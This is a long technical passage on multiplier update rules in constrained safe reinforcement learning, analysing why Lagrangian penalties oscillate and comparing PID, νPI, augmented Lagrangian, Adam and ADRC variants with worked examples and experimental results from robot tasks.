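The slower run also violates the limit more, with a total excess over time of 4.0, compared with 0.81 for the run that overshoots. A run with a smooth cost curve can therefore do more harm than one that oscillates. Stooke and colleagues note that convergence proofs for Lagrangian safe reinforcement learning have relied on updating λ more slowly than the policy. With such slow updates, training can pass through many unsafe policies before the penalty takes full effect.

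The threshold for K_I depends on the problem. With an objective of curvature μ and a constraint of slope a, the eigenvalues that Sohrabi and colleagues calculate imply critical damping at

K_I = μ²/(4a²).

Halving the curvature or doubling the numerical scale of the cost cuts the threshold to a quarter. A gain that worked in one task can therefore cause oscillation in another just because the cost is measured in smaller units. With no curvature, the threshold is zero and the pair circles endlessly, as in L = xy.

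### The quarter-cycle lag

If the cost swings around the limit like a cosine, the running total of its excess over the limit is a sine, which peaks a quarter of a cycle after the cost does. This accounts for the lag in Stooke and colleagues' four-legged robot. In the example at K_I = 4, the lag is 0.29 of a cycle, slightly more than a quarter because the swings are shrinking.

The turning points of λ are the easiest thing to check on a training plot. Under the standard update, λ peaks when the measured cost falls below the limit and reaches a minimum when the cost rises back above it. If the turning points are elsewhere, λ is probably responding to a smoothed or delayed cost, or to something besides the running total.

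The lag alone doesn't show that the penalty causes the swings, because λ would follow a quarter of a cycle behind any regular swing in cost, including one caused by a task that alternates between easy and hard levels. Freezing λ is a better test. In the example, x then moves steadily to its best value and can't oscillate. Another test is to change K_I. A lightly damped loop should swing about twice as fast when K_I is four times as large, while a swing that comes from the task should keep the same period.

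### What the floor at zero changes

The example so far has treated the limit as an equality, with no floor on λ. A floor at zero would not change the run above, where K_I = 4, because λ never falls below 0.45. At K_I = 16 without the floor, λ falls to −1.17 and x rebounds to 1.45. With the floor, λ stops at zero and x rebounds only to 1.21.

The floor on λ matters more when the policy starts out safe. An untrained robot may hardly move, so its cost starts low and rises as it learns. Suppose the example starts at x = 0 and λ = 0. The policy pursues reward with no penalty until x passes 1, when λ starts to rise. Some violation is inevitable because x is already rising by then. Without the floor, λ would turn negative as x rose towards 1 and would reward the policy for adding cost. At K_I = 4, x would then peak at 1.69 instead of 1.36.

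| K_I | Damping ratio | Lowest x, starting from 2 | Total excess, starting from 2 | Highest x, starting from 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1 | 1.00 (approached, never crossed) | 4.0 | 1.74 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.84 | 1.4 | 1.55 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.56 | 0.81 | 1.36 |
| 16 | 0.125 | 0.33 | 0.46 | 1.21 |

A larger K_I sends x further past the limit into excessive caution when the policy starts on the unsafe side, but it reduces the worst violation when the policy starts on the safe side. The second effect may help explain why Stooke and colleagues saw smaller cost swings at higher K_I. Critical damping (K_I = 0.25) prevents overshoot from rest, but a policy that starts out safe is already moving when it reaches the limit, and at this setting it has the worst peak in the table.

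*PPO-EAL* (2026), a paper on safe robot control, suggests that the max operator could itself cause oscillation because it isn't smooth. In this example the floor only makes the swings smaller. If the friction were negative, the floor could still turn growing swings into a repeating cycle, because each cycle would start from the same state, with x at the limit and λ at zero.

### Where the model breaks down

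Deep reinforcement learning departs from this model in several ways, and most of them make the swings harder to predict.

λ accumulates noise in the cost estimates along with the violations. In the example, independent noise in each reading would keep restarting the oscillation, and the variance of x would eventually settle at a level proportional to K_I. Oscillations can therefore persist even with positive damping, as long as the noise continues.

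The cost estimate may include episodes from older policies, so it can lag behind the current policy's cost. At K_I = 4, a delay of 0.26 time units is enough to cancel the damping, so the swings never shrink. At K_I = 0.25, it takes a delay of about 5.5. This tolerance for delay is probably the best argument for a slow penalty, and the equation without delay doesn't show it.

The policy update is an unknown nonlinear function of the network's weights, so the friction matrix A changes during training and may not stay positive definite. Practical safeguards also change the dynamics. For example, Stooke and colleagues divide the policy's objective by 1 + λ to stop a large λ from causing huge parameter changes. The cost is then weighted by λ/(1 + λ), so halving λ from 10 to 5 lowers that weight only from 0.91 to 0.83. This barely changes what the policy is trained to do, so the policy could stay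 too cautious for longer than the linear model predicts.

As the policy gets better at earning reward, the pressure to incur cost can change, which moves λ*. Suppose the best unconstrained x in the example rises at a constant rate r instead of staying at 2. λ then has to rise at the same rate, which requires the cost to stay above the limit by r/K_I. With r = 0.1, this lasting excess is 0.025 at K_I = 4 and 0.4 at K_I = 0.25. A cost curve that is flat but slightly above the limit may therefore come from the same lag as an oscillating one.

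## Which changes to the penalty update damp the oscillation?

Most fixes for the overshoot make λ respond to the latest cost as well as the running total, and leave the policy's optimizer unchanged.

### The PID multiplier rule

Stooke and colleagues set λ with a PID controller, which combines a proportional, an integral and a derivative term. The designer picks a gain for each term (K_P, K_I and K_D), none of them negative. The running total I starts at zero. After each batch of experience, the rule takes four steps:

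1. Measure the current violation, Δ = J_C − d.
2. Measure how far the cost has risen since the last update, ∂ = max(0, J_C − previous J_C).
3. Update the running total, I ← max(0, I + Δ).
4. Set λ = max(0, K_P Δ + K_I I + K_D ∂).

With K_P = K_D = 0, this is the standard update.

Suppose the cost limit is 25, the gains are K_P = 0.1, K_I = 0.01 and K_D = 0.1, and I is 100. If the cost rises from 30 to 35, then Δ is 10, ∂ is 5 and I becomes 110, so λ is 1.0 + 1.1 + 0.5 = 2.6. If the cost then falls to 28, Δ is 3, ∂ is 0 and I becomes 113, so λ drops by almost half to 0.3 + 1.13 = 1.43, even though the cost is still above the limit. The integral term alone would have raised λ from 1.10 to 1.13.

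The floor in step 3 stops a long safe period from building up a negative total, which would delay the response to the next violation. The floor in step 4 stops λ from turning negative and rewarding cost. The floor in step 2 lets the derivative term counter increases in cost without slowing decreases.

The integral term is still necessary. In the one-parameter example, where reward is highest at x = 2 and the limit is 1, λ has to end at 1 to hold x at the limit. A purely proportional penalty, K_P(x − 1), falls to zero there, so x would settle above the limit, at 1.25 if K_P = 3.

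Because cost estimates are noisy, Stooke and colleagues compute the proportional term from a moving average that keeps 95% of its old value at each update. This average reduces the standard deviation of independent noise to about 16% of its original size, but lags the true cost by about 19 updates.

### How the proportional term adds friction

As before, write g for the violation J_C − d and ∇g for its slope in the policy's parameters. Ignoring the floors and the derivative term, λ now changes at the rate

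λ̇ = K_I g + K_P ġ, where ġ = ∇gᵀẋ.

Substituting this into the policy's equation of motion, as Stooke and colleagues do, gives

ẍ + (A + K_P ∇g∇gᵀ)ẋ + K_I g∇g = 0.

The only change from the standard update is that the matrix K_P ∇g∇gᵀ is added to the friction matrix A. The added matrix is positive semidefinite because vᵀ(∇g∇gᵀ)v = (∇gᵀv)² ≥ 0 for any direction v. It makes the energy from the earlier analysis fall faster by K_P ġ². The extra friction acts only while the cost is changing.

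In the example, the equation becomes

ẍ + (1 + K_P)ẋ + K_I(x − 1) = 0.

Each update changes λ by K_I times the violation plus K_P times the change in cost. At K_I = 4, the damping ratio is (1 + K_P)/4, so K_P = 3 gives critical damping. If training starts at x = 2 with λ = 0, x then falls to 1 without crossing it. λ peaks at 1.14, compared with 2.25 when K_P = 0, and starts to fall while x is still at 1.41.

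| K_P (with K_I = 4) | Damping ratio | Lowest x | Total excess | Time to settle within 0.02 | Measurement delay that cancels the damping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.56 | 0.81 | 7.1 | 0.26 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.84 | 0.68 | 4.0 | 0.46 |
| 3 | 1 | 1.00 (never crossed) | 1.0 | 2.9 | 0.48 |
| 7 | 2 | 1.00 (never crossed) | 2.0 | 7.4 | 0.23 |

More damping isn't always better. Beyond critical damping, the policy takes longer to reach the limit and violates it more along the way. At K_P = 7, the loop also tolerates less delay than it did with no proportional term at all. For a policy with curvature μ and a cost with slope a, the eigenvalues that Sohrabi and colleagues derive put critical damping at

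K_P = (2a√K_I − μ)/a².

With no curvature, this is 2√K_I/a, so a proportional term can also stop the endless circling in L = xy.

The starting value of λ affects the total excess cost. The PID rule computes λ directly from Δ, so in the example with K_P = 3, λ starts at about 3 instead of 0. The cost then dips slightly below the limit, to 0.975, but the total excess is only 0.28. An incremental rule that starts at zero has a total excess of 1.0, because it lowers λ as the cost falls and the running total has to make up the difference.

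The derivative term instead acts like added mass, multiplying ẍ by 1 + K_D in the example. That slows the policy down, but it also lowers the damping ratio, and Stooke and colleagues warn that derivative control may be prone to instability. The term helps when a policy starts safe and its cost is rising. When x starts at 0, with K_I = 4 and K_P = 0, setting K_D = 1 halves the speed at which x reaches the limit and lowers the peak from 1.36 to 1.28. If the policy starts unsafe, the one-sided term does nothing during the first fall in cost.

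These calculations ignore the floor on λ, which can change the outcome. *Parametric Resonance in Primal-Dual Learning for Slowly Non-Stationary Constrained MDPs* (2026) studies tasks whose conditions vary slowly and periodically, which can make λ oscillate at a fraction of the task's rate. In theory, adding a proportional term doubled the variation needed to trigger this oscillation, from 0.15 to 0.30. At a variation of 0.4, theory predicted that at least 6 of 10 PID runs would still lock into the oscillation at one frequency, but none did. The paper attributes this to the floor, which the swings in λ were already hitting.

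### Choosing the gains

*CSPO* (2026) points out that PID control adds settings to tune. The right values also depend on the units of reward and cost. Multiplying every reward by 10 multiplies λ* by 10, so all three gains have to grow tenfold to keep the same behaviour. Stooke and colleagues avoid this by rescaling the cost gradient to the same length as the reward gradient, so that λ = 1 gives reward and cost equal influence on the policy, whatever their units.

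Zhang and colleagues use a more elaborate controller that estimates the combined effect of everything that disturbs the cost and adjusts λ to compensate. They show that the PID and standard updates are special cases of its form.

### νPI, momentum and Adam

Sohrabi and colleagues drop the derivative term and build smoothing into the proportional one. Their rule, νPI, keeps a moving average ξ of the violation e = J_C − d:

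ξ_t = νξ_{t−1} + (1 − ν)e_t,

λ_{t+1} = λ_0 + K_P ξ_t + K_I × (sum of all violations so far),

with a floor at zero for inequality limits. With ν = 0, this is an ordinary PI controller. If K_P also equals K_I, each update changes λ by K_I(2e_t − e_{t−1}), which is the optimistic update applied to the multiplier alone.

Momentum adds a fraction m of the previous change to each new one. It speeds up ordinary training, so it seems a natural choice for λ too. The table below compares the next change in λ under each rule, assuming the last violation was 10 and the last update raised λ by 10. All changes in λ are in units of the step size.

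| New violation | Standard | PI with K_P = K_I | Momentum with m = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | +12 | +14 | +17 |
| 8 | +8 | +6 | +13 |
| 4 | +4 | −2 | +9 |
| −2 | −2 | −14 | +3 |

The PI controller starts lowering λ when the violation has shrunk enough, even if the cost is still above the limit. Momentum keeps raising λ even after the cost has dropped below the limit.

Sohrabi and colleagues prove that momentum is a special case of νPI. With step size α, it corresponds to

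ν = m, K_I = α/(1 − m) and K_P = −αm/(1 − m)².

At the common setting m = 0.9, K_I is 10α and K_P is −90α. A positive K_P adds damping, so momentum with this negative K_P reduces it. Nesterov momentum never gives a positive K_P, whatever the sign of m. Ordinary momentum gives a positive K_P when m is negative, which fits the earlier finding that negative momentum helps in games. But this K_P is always less than half of K_I. In one of the sparsity tests described below, the K_P that worked was 12,000 times K_I, so negative momentum could hardly have provided enough damping.

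Adam, the usual optimizer for neural networks, combines momentum with steps divided by the recent size of the gradient. The gradient for a multiplier is the violation, so without this scaling λ rises more slowly as the violation shrinks near the limit. Adam removes that slowdown, because once a small violation has lasted long enough for the scaling to adjust, λ rises about as fast as it would for a large one.

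### Tests on support vector machines and sparse networks

Sohrabi and colleagues first tested the update rules on a problem with a known answer. They trained a hard-margin support vector machine, which finds the boundary that separates two classes by the widest gap, to distinguish two species of iris. Each of the 70 training flowers added one constraint, so the problem had 70 multipliers with a unique correct set of values. They kept the classifier's optimizer fixed and tuned each multiplier rule separately.

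Every update rule that didn't diverge classified the flowers perfectly, so accuracy didn't indicate whether the multipliers were correct. Only νPI reached the correct multiplier values; the standard update, positive and negative momentum, and Adam did not. νPI needed a K_P of at least 1, and a larger K_P made it work over a wider range of K_I. Because the constraints had no noise, smoothing only hurt, and at ν = 0.9 no tested combination of gains converged.

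The image classifiers with a limit on their share of active parameters show what happens when K_P is too large. With a limit of 30%, the final share changed steadily with K_P:

| K_P | Final share of active parameters (limit 30%) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 16.1% |
| 4 | 21.3% |
| 8 | 26.0% |
| 12 | 28.4% |
| 14.4 | 29.8% |
| 16 | 30.8% |
| 24 | 35.7% |

With too much damping, the share was still above the limit when training ended after a fixed 200 epochs. For a safety limit, that would be worse than overshooting into excessive caution. The steady trend does make tuning simple, because a designer can keep halving the range of candidate values. Adam showed no such trend. Some of its step sizes brought the share almost exactly to the 50% limit, but a step size of 0.01 left training accuracy at 95.3%, compared with 98% for νPI.

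A single K_P can also work for several limits at once. With a 70% limit on each of eight layers, the standard update left the layers between 5 and 28 points below the limit. With νPI at K_P = 8, they ended between 1.7 points below and 0.1 above, and training accuracy rose from 92.0% to 95.1%. With a 10% limit per layer, the layers again ended closer to the limit under νPI than under the standard update, and training accuracy was higher (81.4% vs. 71.0%). Average test accuracy was lower under νPI (42.8% vs. 49.6%), but it varied widely between runs under both updates.

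Smoothing helps when the measurements fluctuate. Sohrabi and colleagues also trained a classifier to give positive predictions at equal rates across ten groups defined by race and gender. Without smoothing, the proportional term amplified the fluctuations and made the multipliers unstable. With smoothing (ν = 0.99), νPI reduced the largest violation faster than the standard update, although both ended at about 1.7%.

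### Why dual restarts need exact measurements

A simpler remedy is to discard the accumulated penalty. *Controlled Sparsity via Constrained Optimization* (2022) introduced dual restarts, which reset λ to zero as soon as the cost falls below the limit. In game terms, this is the enforcer's best response, because any positive λ raises L when the cost is below the limit.

Dual restarts worked well in the sparsity tests, where the share of active parameters is known exactly. With a 10% limit on each layer, they reached 73.1% test accuracy, far ahead of νPI. With a single limit for the whole network, they usually finished one or two points above it.

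The one-parameter example shows why restarts tend to leave the policy over the limit. Starting from x = 2 with K_I = 4, x reaches the limit with λ at 2.25. The reset removes the whole penalty, so x immediately starts rising and reaches 1.36 before λ has grown enough to bring it back. Because λ resets each time x returns to the limit, it never settles at its correct value of 1, and the policy cycles between 1 and 1.36 forever, exceeding the limit by 0.22 on average.

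Noise makes this worse. Suppose training has found the right policy and the right λ, with the cost exactly at the limit. If the noise is symmetric, half of all cost measurements fall below the limit, and each of those resets λ to zero. Sohrabi and colleagues add that rounding errors and brief dips in cost can trigger the same mistaken reset. Dual restarts are therefore a poor fit for reinforcement learning, where cost estimates are always noisy.

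### The augmented Lagrangian

An older remedy, from 1969, changes the policy's objective instead of the multiplier rule. The augmented Lagrangian adds a quadratic penalty with weight c:

J_R − λ(J_C − d) − (c/2)(J_C − d)².

The gradient of the augmented Lagrangian weights the cost gradient by λ + c(J_C − d) instead of λ alone. Ramirez and Lacoste-Julien (2025) prove that this method is equivalent to PI control in *Dual Optimistic Ascent (PI Control) Is the Augmented Lagrangian Method in Disguise*.

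For an equality constraint, the argument takes three lines. Write g_t for the violation after step t and p_t for the effective price. Then

p_t = λ_t + c g_t and λ_t = λ_{t−1} + η g_t,

so p_t − p_{t−1} = η g_t + c(g_t − g_{t−1}).

The last line is the PI rule with K_I = η and K_P = c. If the starting values match, the policy receives the same gradient at every step under both methods, so it follows the same path. This holds for any optimizer that uses only gradients, including Adam.

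The result weakens one argument for PI control over the quadratic penalty. Stooke and colleagues wrote that the quadratic penalty adds a curvature term, c g∇²g, to the friction matrix, and that this term might not be positive semidefinite. But under PI control λ already includes K_P g, so λ∇²g contains the same term. PI control still has the practical advantage that it doesn't require changing the policy's objective.

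It also fills a gap in the theory of optimism, whose standard results assume that both players use it. Ramirez and Lacoste-Julien show that optimism on the multiplier alone can make solutions stable that plain gradient descent-ascent can't reach. The earlier van der Pol game, in which the policy does worst exactly at the limit, is a case in point. With a proportional term it becomes

ẍ + (K_P − 1 + x²)ẋ + x = 0.

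At K_P = 0, the friction is negative near x = 0, which produces the limit cycle. When K_P is above 1, the friction is positive everywhere, and x settles at the limit as long as λ stays above zero. More generally, under standard regularity conditions, a large enough K_P with small enough steps makes every strict local solution stable. The method has no other stable resting points.

Safety limits are usually inequalities, and the theorem is weaker for those. The PI rule applies the floor at zero once per update, while the augmented Lagrangian applies it again when computing the effective multiplier, so the two methods can follow different paths. Ramirez and Lacoste-Julien prove only that the methods are stable at the same solutions, provided that every limit either binds with a positive λ or has slack with λ at zero. The result doesn't cover the path from a distant starting point, where an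 untrained policy does much of its damage.

In reinforcement learning, some versions of the augmented Lagrangian, including one in *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), penalise only cost above the limit, so they add no damping once the cost falls below it. The full augmented Lagrangian keeps its penalty active until the cost is λ/c below the limit. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* extends the approach to networks that produce a separate λ for each state.

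### Damping against ill-conditioning

Ramirez and Lacoste-Julien prove that oscillation near a solution disappears once K_P exceeds some finite value. But raising K_P further makes the problem ill-conditioned, so some errors shrink much faster than others. In the example with K_P = 99, one component of the error decays at a rate of about 100 and the other at 0.04. The fast component limits the policy to tiny steps, so the slow one takes a very large number of steps to decay.

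The best K_P depends on the curvature at the solution, which isn't known in advance. Ramirez and Lacoste-Julien therefore double K_P whenever the violation fails to shrink by at least 1%, a schedule borrowed from the augmented Lagrangian literature. This removed the overshoot in a one-variable problem without noise. The schedule might work badly in reinforcement learning, because noise alone would often make the violation appear to grow, triggering a doubling that the schedule never reverses.

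### What changes when PPO takes several steps

The equivalence holds only if λ changes after every policy step. Stooke and colleagues used Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which takes several gradient steps on each batch of experience. In their runs it took eight steps for each update of λ. The first step matches the augmented Lagrangian. During the other seven, the PI penalty weight stays fixed, whereas the augmented Lagrangian's would keep changing with the cost.

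In the one-parameter example, suppose each policy step closes 10% of the gap between x and its best value for the current penalty weight, and K_I is small. PI control is then stable for K_P up to about 19 with one policy step per penalty update, but only up to about 2.5 with eight. With eight steps and K_P = 3, each swing is about 28% larger than the last, so the proportional term causes the oscillation it is meant to prevent. An explicit quadratic penalty is still stable up to c = 19, because the penalty weight responds at every policy step.

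If each step closes only 1% of the gap, eight steps lower the ceiling from 199 to about 25, which leaves plenty of room. That may be why proportional control still damped the cost swings in Stooke and colleagues' Safety Gym experiments. Ramirez and Lacoste-Julien say their analysis explains this damping, but strictly speaking their theorem doesn't cover runs with eight policy steps per update.

The explicit augmented Lagrangian is recommended for training with many policy steps. It is also recommended for optimizers that use second derivatives, because it has the same gradients as the proportional update but different curvature. With PPO, however, adjusting the penalty at every gradient step requires a new cost estimate each time, and the only data available come from the policy that collected the batch. A precaution that takes less computation is to lower the proportional gain, K_P, roughly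 in proportion to the number of policy steps per update.

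## How well do damped penalties work in safe reinforcement learning experiments?

Adding a proportional term to the penalty reduced violations in all four robot tasks where Stooke and colleagues measured total excess cost. Later studies found smaller and less consistent benefits, but two of them used much weaker proportional terms.

### The Safety Gym experiments

Stooke and colleagues used three simulated robots: a point robot, a car, and Doggo, a four-legged robot with 12 joints. Each episode lasts 1,000 steps. Reaching a goal earns a large reward, and a new goal appears at a random place. The cost limits were 25 for the point robot's goal task, 50 for the car's button-pressing task, 50 for Doggo's harder goal task, and 200 for its button task. PPO without a penalty far exceeded all these limits.

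λ changed once per batch of 13,312 steps, which is only about 13 episodes' worth of experience, so the cost estimates were noisy. Stooke and colleagues varied K_I over several orders of magnitude at each of three proportional gains (K_P = 0, 0.25 and 1) and averaged four runs per setting. The sweep makes the comparison fairer, because it gave the standard update (K_P = 0) many chances to find a good K_I.

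With the standard update, the cost oscillated or overshot and settled slowly in most of the environments. In Doggo's goal task, proportional control reduced most of the oscillation to the level of the noise whenever K_I was above 0.0001. In all four tasks, it lowered the total excess cost when K_I was below about 0.1. At higher values of K_I, the integral term dominated and the proportional term made little difference. Proportional control also reached combinations of high return and low total excess cost that the standard update didn't reach at any K_I. In Doggo's button task, K_P = 1 and K_I = 0.01 damped the oscillations at limits of 50, 100, 150 and 200.

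Derivative control helped when the cost was rising towards the limit. In Doggo's button task, it removed the overshoot both with and without a proportional term. In two other tasks, Stooke and colleagues raised the limit after 5 million steps, from 10 to 35 for the point robot and from 50 to 100 for the car. With derivative control, the cost rose more gradually towards the new limit and overshot it less. The derivative term needed heavy filtering and used smoothed costs 15 updates apart, presumably because the difference between consecutive estimates is mostly noise.

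### Why a faster penalty swung less but earned less

Without a proportional term, raising K_I in Doggo's goal task made the cost swings shorter and smaller until they disappeared. The return eventually fell too. The shrinking swings are puzzling because the oscillator model predicts less damping at higher K_I.

The damping ratio describes how quickly the swings shrink from one to the next, but says nothing about how large they are to begin with. Take the one-parameter example again, with the policy resting at the limit. Suppose it discovers a shortcut, so that the best unconstrained x suddenly rises by 1. λ must then rise by 1 to hold the policy at the limit. If friction is small, energy conservation gives the size of the swings that follow:

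swing in x ≈ 1/√K_I and swing in λ ≈ 1.

Raising the integral gain K_I from 4 to 400 makes the penalty respond faster and shrinks the cost swing from about 0.5 to 0.05, so the oscillation is harder to see in the cost curve. The penalty multiplier λ still swings by about 1 on either side of its new value, and it does so ten times as fast.

Noise in the cost estimates makes λ swing even more. In the same model, independent noise gives λ a variance proportional to K_I(1 + K_I), so a hundredfold increase in K_I multiplies the standard deviation of λ by between 10 and 100.

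In Stooke and colleagues' experiments on Doggo's button task, the cost responded quickly with K_I = 0.1 and no proportional term, but the weight on cost jumped between its extremes during the first 500 updates. When that weight is near its maximum, the policy learns almost nothing about earning reward. With K_I = 0.001 and a proportional term, the weight stayed fairly steady, so the policy could learn from the reward at every update, and its return was higher. A flat cost curve is therefore weak evidence of a well-damped penalty unless λ is also steady.

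### Keeping the penalty on a usable scale

As noted earlier, Stooke and colleagues divided the objective by 1 + λ, which gives

(1 − u)J_R − uJ_C, where u = λ/(1 + λ).

Dividing the objective by a positive constant doesn't change which policy is best for a fixed λ. Both the standard and the PID runs used this rescaling, so it can't explain the difference between them.

Rescaling weakens the penalty's response when λ is large. A small change in λ moves the rescaled penalty weight, u, a hundred times as much at λ = 0 as at λ = 9. Stooke and colleagues suggested controlling u directly but left that experiment for later.

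They also tested gradient balancing, which rescales the cost gradient to the length of the reward gradient. In the point robot's goal task, with K_P = 0.1 and K_I = 0.001, they multiplied all rewards by 0.1, 1 or 10. The three versions trained very differently without balancing, but their costs and returns followed nearly the same path with it. An alternative that compared how far each gradient moved the policy's output distribution also worked, but less uniformly.

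Balancing makes λ = 1 a natural starting value, though not necessarily the right final one. If the gradients were exact, a policy with a nonzero reward gradient could stop changing only at λ = 1, because two gradients of equal length can cancel only when weighted equally. Spoor and colleagues balanced the gradients in every run, but the fixed multipliers they chose for their cost limits ranged from 0.07 to 7.95, probably because the measured lengths mostly reflect sampling noise, which remains even when the true gradients cancel.

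### A larger comparison with no consistent winner

The March 2026 revision of Spoor and colleagues' study covers 2,480 runs on eight tasks from Safety-Gymnasium, a successor to Safety Gym. In four tasks, the point robot moves around an arena; in the other four, simulated walking and hopping robots must move fast without breaking a speed limit. Besides the runs with 25 fixed multipliers described earlier, the researchers compared three ways of meeting each of two cost limits per task: a fixed λ chosen from those runs, gradient ascent on λ (the standard update) and PI control. Every setting had 10 runs of 35 million steps.

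The table gives average return and average cost over the last 5% of training for eight of the 16 combinations of task and cost limit. An asterisk marks a cost above the limit.

| Task and cost limit | Fixed λ: return, cost | Gradient ascent: return, cost | PI: return, cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point robot, circle, 10 | 43.4, 3.9 | 42.4, 9.6 | 41.3, 4.1 |
| Point robot, circle, 25 | 45.2, 4.8 | 41.8, 19.9 | 46.1, 23.4 |
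| Point robot, goal, 10 | 5.8, 8.5 | 6.6, 9.1 | 22.3, 27.5* |
| Point robot, goal, 25 | 23.8, 25.5* | 22.8, 25.5* | 24.7, 30.8* |
| Point robot, push, 25 | 5.0, 28.1* | 4.4, 25.4* | 5.5, 20.4 |
| Hopper, speed limit, 25 | 1,292, 6.3 | 1,683, 24.5 | 1,444, 26.6* |
| Ant, speed limit, 25 | −2,602, 0.5 | 3,387, 27.8* | 3,332, 18.6 |
| HalfCheetah, speed limit, 400 | 4,089, 284 | 2,940, 315 | 3,366, 387 |

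Gradient ascent kept the average cost within the limit in 12 of the 16 combinations, and PI and the fixed multiplier each did so in nine. Among the methods that met the limit, gradient ascent had the highest return in seven combinations, PI in six and the fixed multiplier in two. No method met the limit in the remaining combination, the goal task at a limit of 25.

These counts exaggerate some tiny differences. In that goal task, gradient ascent failed with an average cost of 25.5, only 2% above the limit. Costs also varied widely between runs. In the circle task with a limit of 25, gradient ascent had an average cost of 19.9 with a standard deviation of 7.7, so some runs probably exceeded the limit. Spoor and colleagues suggest that developers might need to train with a stricter limit than the one they want to meet.

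Spoor and colleagues advise testing at more than one cost limit, and the results support this, since a ranking at one limit often did not hold at the other. They recommend choosing limits from both the steep and flat parts of the curve of return against cost, such as 15 and 40 for the goal task.

### Why the comparison says little about damping

Spoor and colleagues set both K_P and K_I to 0.0001 in their PI controller, whereas Stooke and colleagues used a K_P of 0.25 to 1, which is 2,500 to 10,000 times larger. Stooke and colleagues also list a cost scaling of one tenth among their training settings, while Spoor and colleagues list none. If Stooke and colleagues' controller received the scaled cost, its gains were effectively ten times smaller, and its K_P was 250 to 1,000 times larger than Spoor and colleagues'.

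The ratio of the proportional gain to the integral gain, K_P/K_I, does not depend on the scale of the cost, because rescaling the cost changes both terms equally. It equals the number of updates a steady violation takes to make the integral term as large as the proportional term. If the ratio is 1, this takes a single update, so the proportional term provides almost no damping for a swing that lasts hundreds of updates.

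| Study | Runs per setting | K_P | K_I | K_P/K_I |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stooke and colleagues, moderate K_I | 4 | 0.25 or 1 | 0.001 | 250 or 1,000 |
| Zhang and colleagues, PID baseline | 5 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 10 |
| Spoor and colleagues | 10 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 1 |

Spoor and colleagues' PI controller was in effect a slow integral controller, because its proportional term was so small. When the cost was 25 above the limit, that term added 0.0025 to λ, whereas the fixed multipliers they chose were all at least 0.07 and mostly around 1 or higher.

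The PI controller's slowness probably explains its worst result, which came in the goal task at a limit of 10. The chosen fixed multiplier there was 4.67. The controller started at λ = 1, so its running total had to add the other 3.67. At K_I = 0.0001, that requires the cost above the limit, summed over all updates, to reach 36,700. With one penalty update per 20,000 steps, a run has 1,750 updates, so the cost would have to average about 31 throughout training for λ to reach 4.67 by the end. The cost was still 27.5 in the last 5% of training, which suggests that λ was still rising toward 4.67.

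Gradient ascent had a step size of 0.035, so even as a plain integral controller it would move λ 350 times as fast as this PI controller. The experiment therefore compares a fast penalty with a slow one, and neither has much damping. It shows that PI control with very small gains has no consistent advantage, but it doesn't test Stooke and colleagues' claim that a substantial proportional term reduces oscillation. Its main table covers only the end of training, so it would leave out violations from early swings. Spoor and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only one set of PI gains and recommend testing more.

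### What Adam does to the standard update

The gradient-ascent baseline may not have been a plain integral controller either. Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL*, found that with Adam, the size of a violation has almost no effect on the first update of λ. They tested whether a vision-language model, which compares camera images with text descriptions, could warn a driving policy of collisions. Before each update of λ, they added the model's average danger score to the measured violation.

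The added score had almost no effect. Because Adam divides the violation by its recent size, the penalty weight λ changes by the full learning rate on the first update, whether the cost is 1 or 100 above the limit. The added score could affect that update only by making a violation look like a safety margin, or the reverse. This never happened in 8,572 updates from 189 runs, because the added score was never larger than 0.005, while the cost was typically about 15 away from the limit. When Tetteh and Fleming replayed the logs without the added score, λ differed by at most 0.00036 in any run.

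With Adam, the size of a violation after the first update matters only relative to earlier ones, so large early violations can slow the penalty's response to later, smaller ones. Suppose the learning rate is 0.035 and the cost stays 50 above the limit for 50 updates, then drops to 5 above it. With Adam's usual settings, λ rises by 0.035 per update at first, but by only about 0.005 per update 50 updates after the drop, because the average that Adam divides by still includes the early violations.

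Because Adam normalizes its updates, multiplying every cost and the limit by 10 leaves the path of λ almost unchanged, whereas a plain integral controller would respond ten times as strongly. But Adam's momentum reduces damping. Without the extra term, Tetteh and Fleming's update is the standard Adam update in the software package OmniSafe. Spoor and colleagues used the same package, so their gradient-ascent baseline was probably an Adam update too. The "standard Lagrangian" in OmniSafe studies may therefore behave differently from the integral controller that Stooke and colleagues tested.

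### ADRC: estimating the drift and tightening the limit gradually

Zhang and colleagues replaced the PID rule with active disturbance rejection control (ADRC), a method from industrial engineering. It assumes a simple model for the cost C:

C̈ = f − λ.

The term f covers everything that pushes the cost around apart from the penalty, such as changes in the policy as it learns to earn more reward. Because the controller knows λ and can measure the cost, it can estimate f from what is left over. If λ is 2 but the cost is still accelerating upwards at 0.5, f must be 2.5. The estimate f̂ moves towards f at a rate set by the observer gain ω_o:

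rate of change of f̂ = ω_o(f − f̂).

The controller then adds f̂ to λ to cancel the drift. A larger ω_o tracks changes faster but passes more measurement noise into λ.

ADRC also avoids demanding the full reduction in cost at once. It replaces the limit d with a moving target r, which starts at the current cost and approaches d without crossing it. If the cost is initially steady at C_0, the target after time t is

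r(t) = d + (C_0 − d)(1 + c_r t)e^(−c_r t),

where c_r sets the speed. Starting from a cost of 65 with a limit of 25 and c_r = 0.1, the target is about 54 at time 10, 41 at time 20 and 27 at time 50. The error that drives λ therefore starts at zero instead of 40, which limits the build-up that causes overshoot. The full penalty rule is

λ = k_ap(C − r) + k_ad(Ċ − ṙ) + f̂ − r̈,

with a floor at zero. The gains k_ap and k_ad set the response to the tracking error and to its rate of change.

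If the estimate f̂ were perfect, the tracking error e = C − r would obey

ë + k_ad ė + k_ap e = 0.

The designer could then choose the friction directly instead of depending on the policy's curvature. But the gains in Zhang and colleagues' main settings, k_ap = 0.1 and k_ad = 0.01, would provide very little friction. The damping ratio would be 0.016, so each cycle would be only about 10% smaller than the last. Critical damping would need a k_ad of about 0.63. The idealised model therefore doesn't explain why these settings worked.

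Stronger gains may be part of the explanation. Apart from the moving target, ADRC is a PID controller with

K_P = k_ap + ω_o k_ad, K_I = ω_o k_ap and K_D = ω_o + k_ad.

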